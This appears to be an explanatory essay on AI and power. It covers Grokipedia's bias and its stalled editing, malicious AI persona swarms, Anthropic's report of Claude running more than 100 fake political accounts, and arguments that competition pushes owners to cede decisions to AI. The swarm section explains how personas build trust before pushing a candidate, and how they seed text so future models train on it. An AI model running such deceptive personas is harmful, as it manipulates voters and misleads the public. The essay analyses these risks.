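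Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked four language models to judge 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. The models rated 39 per cent of Grokipedia's articles as biased and 30 per cent of Wikipedia's. Most of the biased articles flattered their subjects. Grokipedia favoured politicians on the economic right and was less favourable to social liberals, whom Wikipedia favoured. The models applied very different standards. Claude rated only a quarter of articles as neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87 per cent as neutral. All four still found Grokipedia more biased than Wikipedia, with Grok finding the smallest difference.

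### How far does Grokipedia follow its owner?

The overall tilt to the right matches Musk's stated aim of correcting a left-wing encyclopedia, and it is the strongest evidence in this case that an owner can spread his outlook through a machine. But the most liberal Democrats also got more sympathetic biographies, which Musk is unlikely to have asked for. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. It could have learned to do this from its training data without anyone intending it.

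They also checked for favouritism toward candidates. Musk's political action committee, a group that raises and spends campaign money, spent heavily in the 2024 and 2026 elections. Yet the biographies of 27 Republicans in races where it spent at least $100,000 were not significantly further right than those of 31 Republicans in similarly contested races. With so few politicians, the test could have missed a small effect. It also can't show whether Musk tried to help his candidates and failed, or never tried.

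DiResta and Robertson found no Grokipedia article that had changed after 24 April 2026, and 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision. Many readers had asked Grok to add that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had sold shares to the public in June, but the SpaceX article still did not mention it. xAI gave no public explanation for the halt. Edits resumed in late September, and ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) reports that a new version followed on the 30th.

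If the company stopped the editing on purpose, it had the power to do so, and it lost little by stopping because hardly anything depended on the site. If the system broke and nobody repaired it for five months, the owner had control but wasn't using it. Neither explanation suggests that Grok had taken over the encyclopedia.

### One campaigner, thousands of voices

Propaganda is a clearer case of people gaining influence through AI. In January 2026 *Science* published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Maria Ressa and colleagues. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled personas that keep stable identities and memories, vary their wording while pursuing a common goal, and adapt to people's reactions. The personas work across several platforms and need little human supervision.

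Members of a swarm could, for example, join a gardening forum, chat about tomatoes for months, and then start mentioning a candidate. Readers might believe that many people had independently reached the same opinion. A swarm could also fill the web with text so that future models would learn from it. The swarm would create most of this content on its own, since the operator would not read each message.

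In a 2025 report on misuse of its models, Anthropic described a commercial operator that sold political influence to clients and used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should like, share or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of the content went viral. Anthropic did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

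A campaign can reach many accounts and still have very little influence. In 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues reported that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to Russia's human-written Twitter campaign around the 2016 American election. They detected no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to have more influence because they can hold conversations, where AI has proved most persuasive. No one has yet measured a swarm's influence on a whole electorate.

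### Who profits from central ownership?

Farrell and colleagues argue that stories of machines against humans distract from a conflict between groups of humans. Writers and publishers need each other, but each would like to pay the other less. Large models sharpen this old conflict because they process almost everyone's writing at once and belong to a few companies. Those owners may take the efficiency gains while other people lose out. For example, a local reporter spends a week on a story, and a chatbot gives its substance to thousands of readers who never visit her paper's website. Whether she gets paid depends much more on whether reporters can organise than on whether the chatbot is an agent.

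Narayanan and Kapoor add that some remedies for dangerous AI would concentrate influence further. If governments license only a few developers or ban open models, everyone comes to depend on those few developers, and a single failure or abuse can affect the whole society. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have many people hold the technology and defend against misuse in other ways, as email providers do when they filter out fraudulent messages regardless of who wrote them.

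Open models weaken an owner's control. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, retrained to discuss subjects the original avoided. But the operator of a swarm can retrain an open model in the same way.

### Owners who have to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues think that competition will eventually push owners to hand over decisions to AI as well. Suppose the head of an investment firm reviews every large trade that her AI proposes. A rival stops reviewing trades and acts faster. If the AI is usually right, the rival earns more and attracts her clients, so she starts reviewing only the largest trades, and later only a monthly summary. She still owns the firm, takes the profits and can overrule the AI. But she no longer knows enough to tell when to overrule it, and her investors may replace her if she does so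 often. Generals and presidents could end up in the same position if rival states act on AI advice within seconds.

An owner's wealth would not protect her from losing influence, because that wealth would depend on letting the system continue. Influence would pass from the public to a small group of owners, who would really hold it for a time, and then in practice to the systems whose choices they oversee.

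The argument depends on strong competition, which concentration can reduce. A company with no serious rivals can take its time, and so can a government that fears no other. Musk could leave Grokipedia unedited for five months because neither his companies nor his fortune depended on it. A sole owner would not have to compete with anyone, though she might still be unable to understand what her systems were doing.

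### Testing an owner's control

The two accounts predict different results when an owner wants a system to behave differently. To test them, one could ask an AI company to change its model's answers on a harmless subject, such as which of two spellings to prefer, and then measure how far those answers moved, whether answers on other subjects moved too, and how long the change lasted. Grok's owner would succeed in changing single answers but have less success with its general outlook, since attempts to move it to the right also moved some answers to the left.

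An owner with the legal power to overrule her firm's AI may not be able to afford to keep doing so. Suppose the firm makes £5 of profit on every £100 of sales. If overruling the AI costs £1 per £100 of sales, she gives up a fifth of the profit and can carry on. If it costs £6, the firm loses money, and she can carry on only until her funds run out.

If the concentration objection is right, this cost should stay low as AI takes on more work, and output should keep serving the owners' interests even when those interests conflict with efficiency. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the cost should rise as firms dismiss the staff who could do the work without AI, and owners should overrule their systems less often even when they dislike the results. Researchers could measure the cost every year by asking firms to run one department without AI for a week and recording the losses.

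No one has yet published such a series, so the evidence covers only the present. Owners can change a model's answers within a day, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training for weeks. For now, this evidence favours the objection over Harari's view, but it doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument is about a later stage.

### Remedies that conflict

The choice between the accounts matters because a remedy for one problem can aggravate the other.

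| Measure | If owners gain the influence | If competition forces owners to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up AI companies | Helps, since no owner can slant everyone's answers | May hurt, since more rivals mean more pressure to delegate |
| Licensing only a few developers | Hurts, since it protects those who already have power | May help, since a few firms can agree to slow down more easily |
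| Legal limits on what any firm may hand over to AI | Helps little against an owner who directs the system herself | Helps, since careful firms no longer lose to careless ones |
| Public records of changes to a system's instructions | Helps to expose manipulation | Helps to show whether people still make the changes |
| Independent tests of whether owners can redirect a system | Helps to show who is responsible | Helps to detect a loss of control early |

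The last two measures would be useful under either account. xAI has published Grok's instructions, which is a small example, though they don't reveal what happened in training. Records also have to stay reliable. After a mass rewrite of Grokipedia in March 2026, its public log began to list many accepted edits as rejected, even where the articles still contained the changes.

Institutions that people can run without AI would also help in both cases, because they give the public an alternative to an owner's version of events and preserve the skills needed to replace a system that has gone wrong. Wikipedia, whose edit histories and arguments are public, is one example. But Adair describes its volunteer editors as overworked, and they are now debating how much of the work to give to AI.
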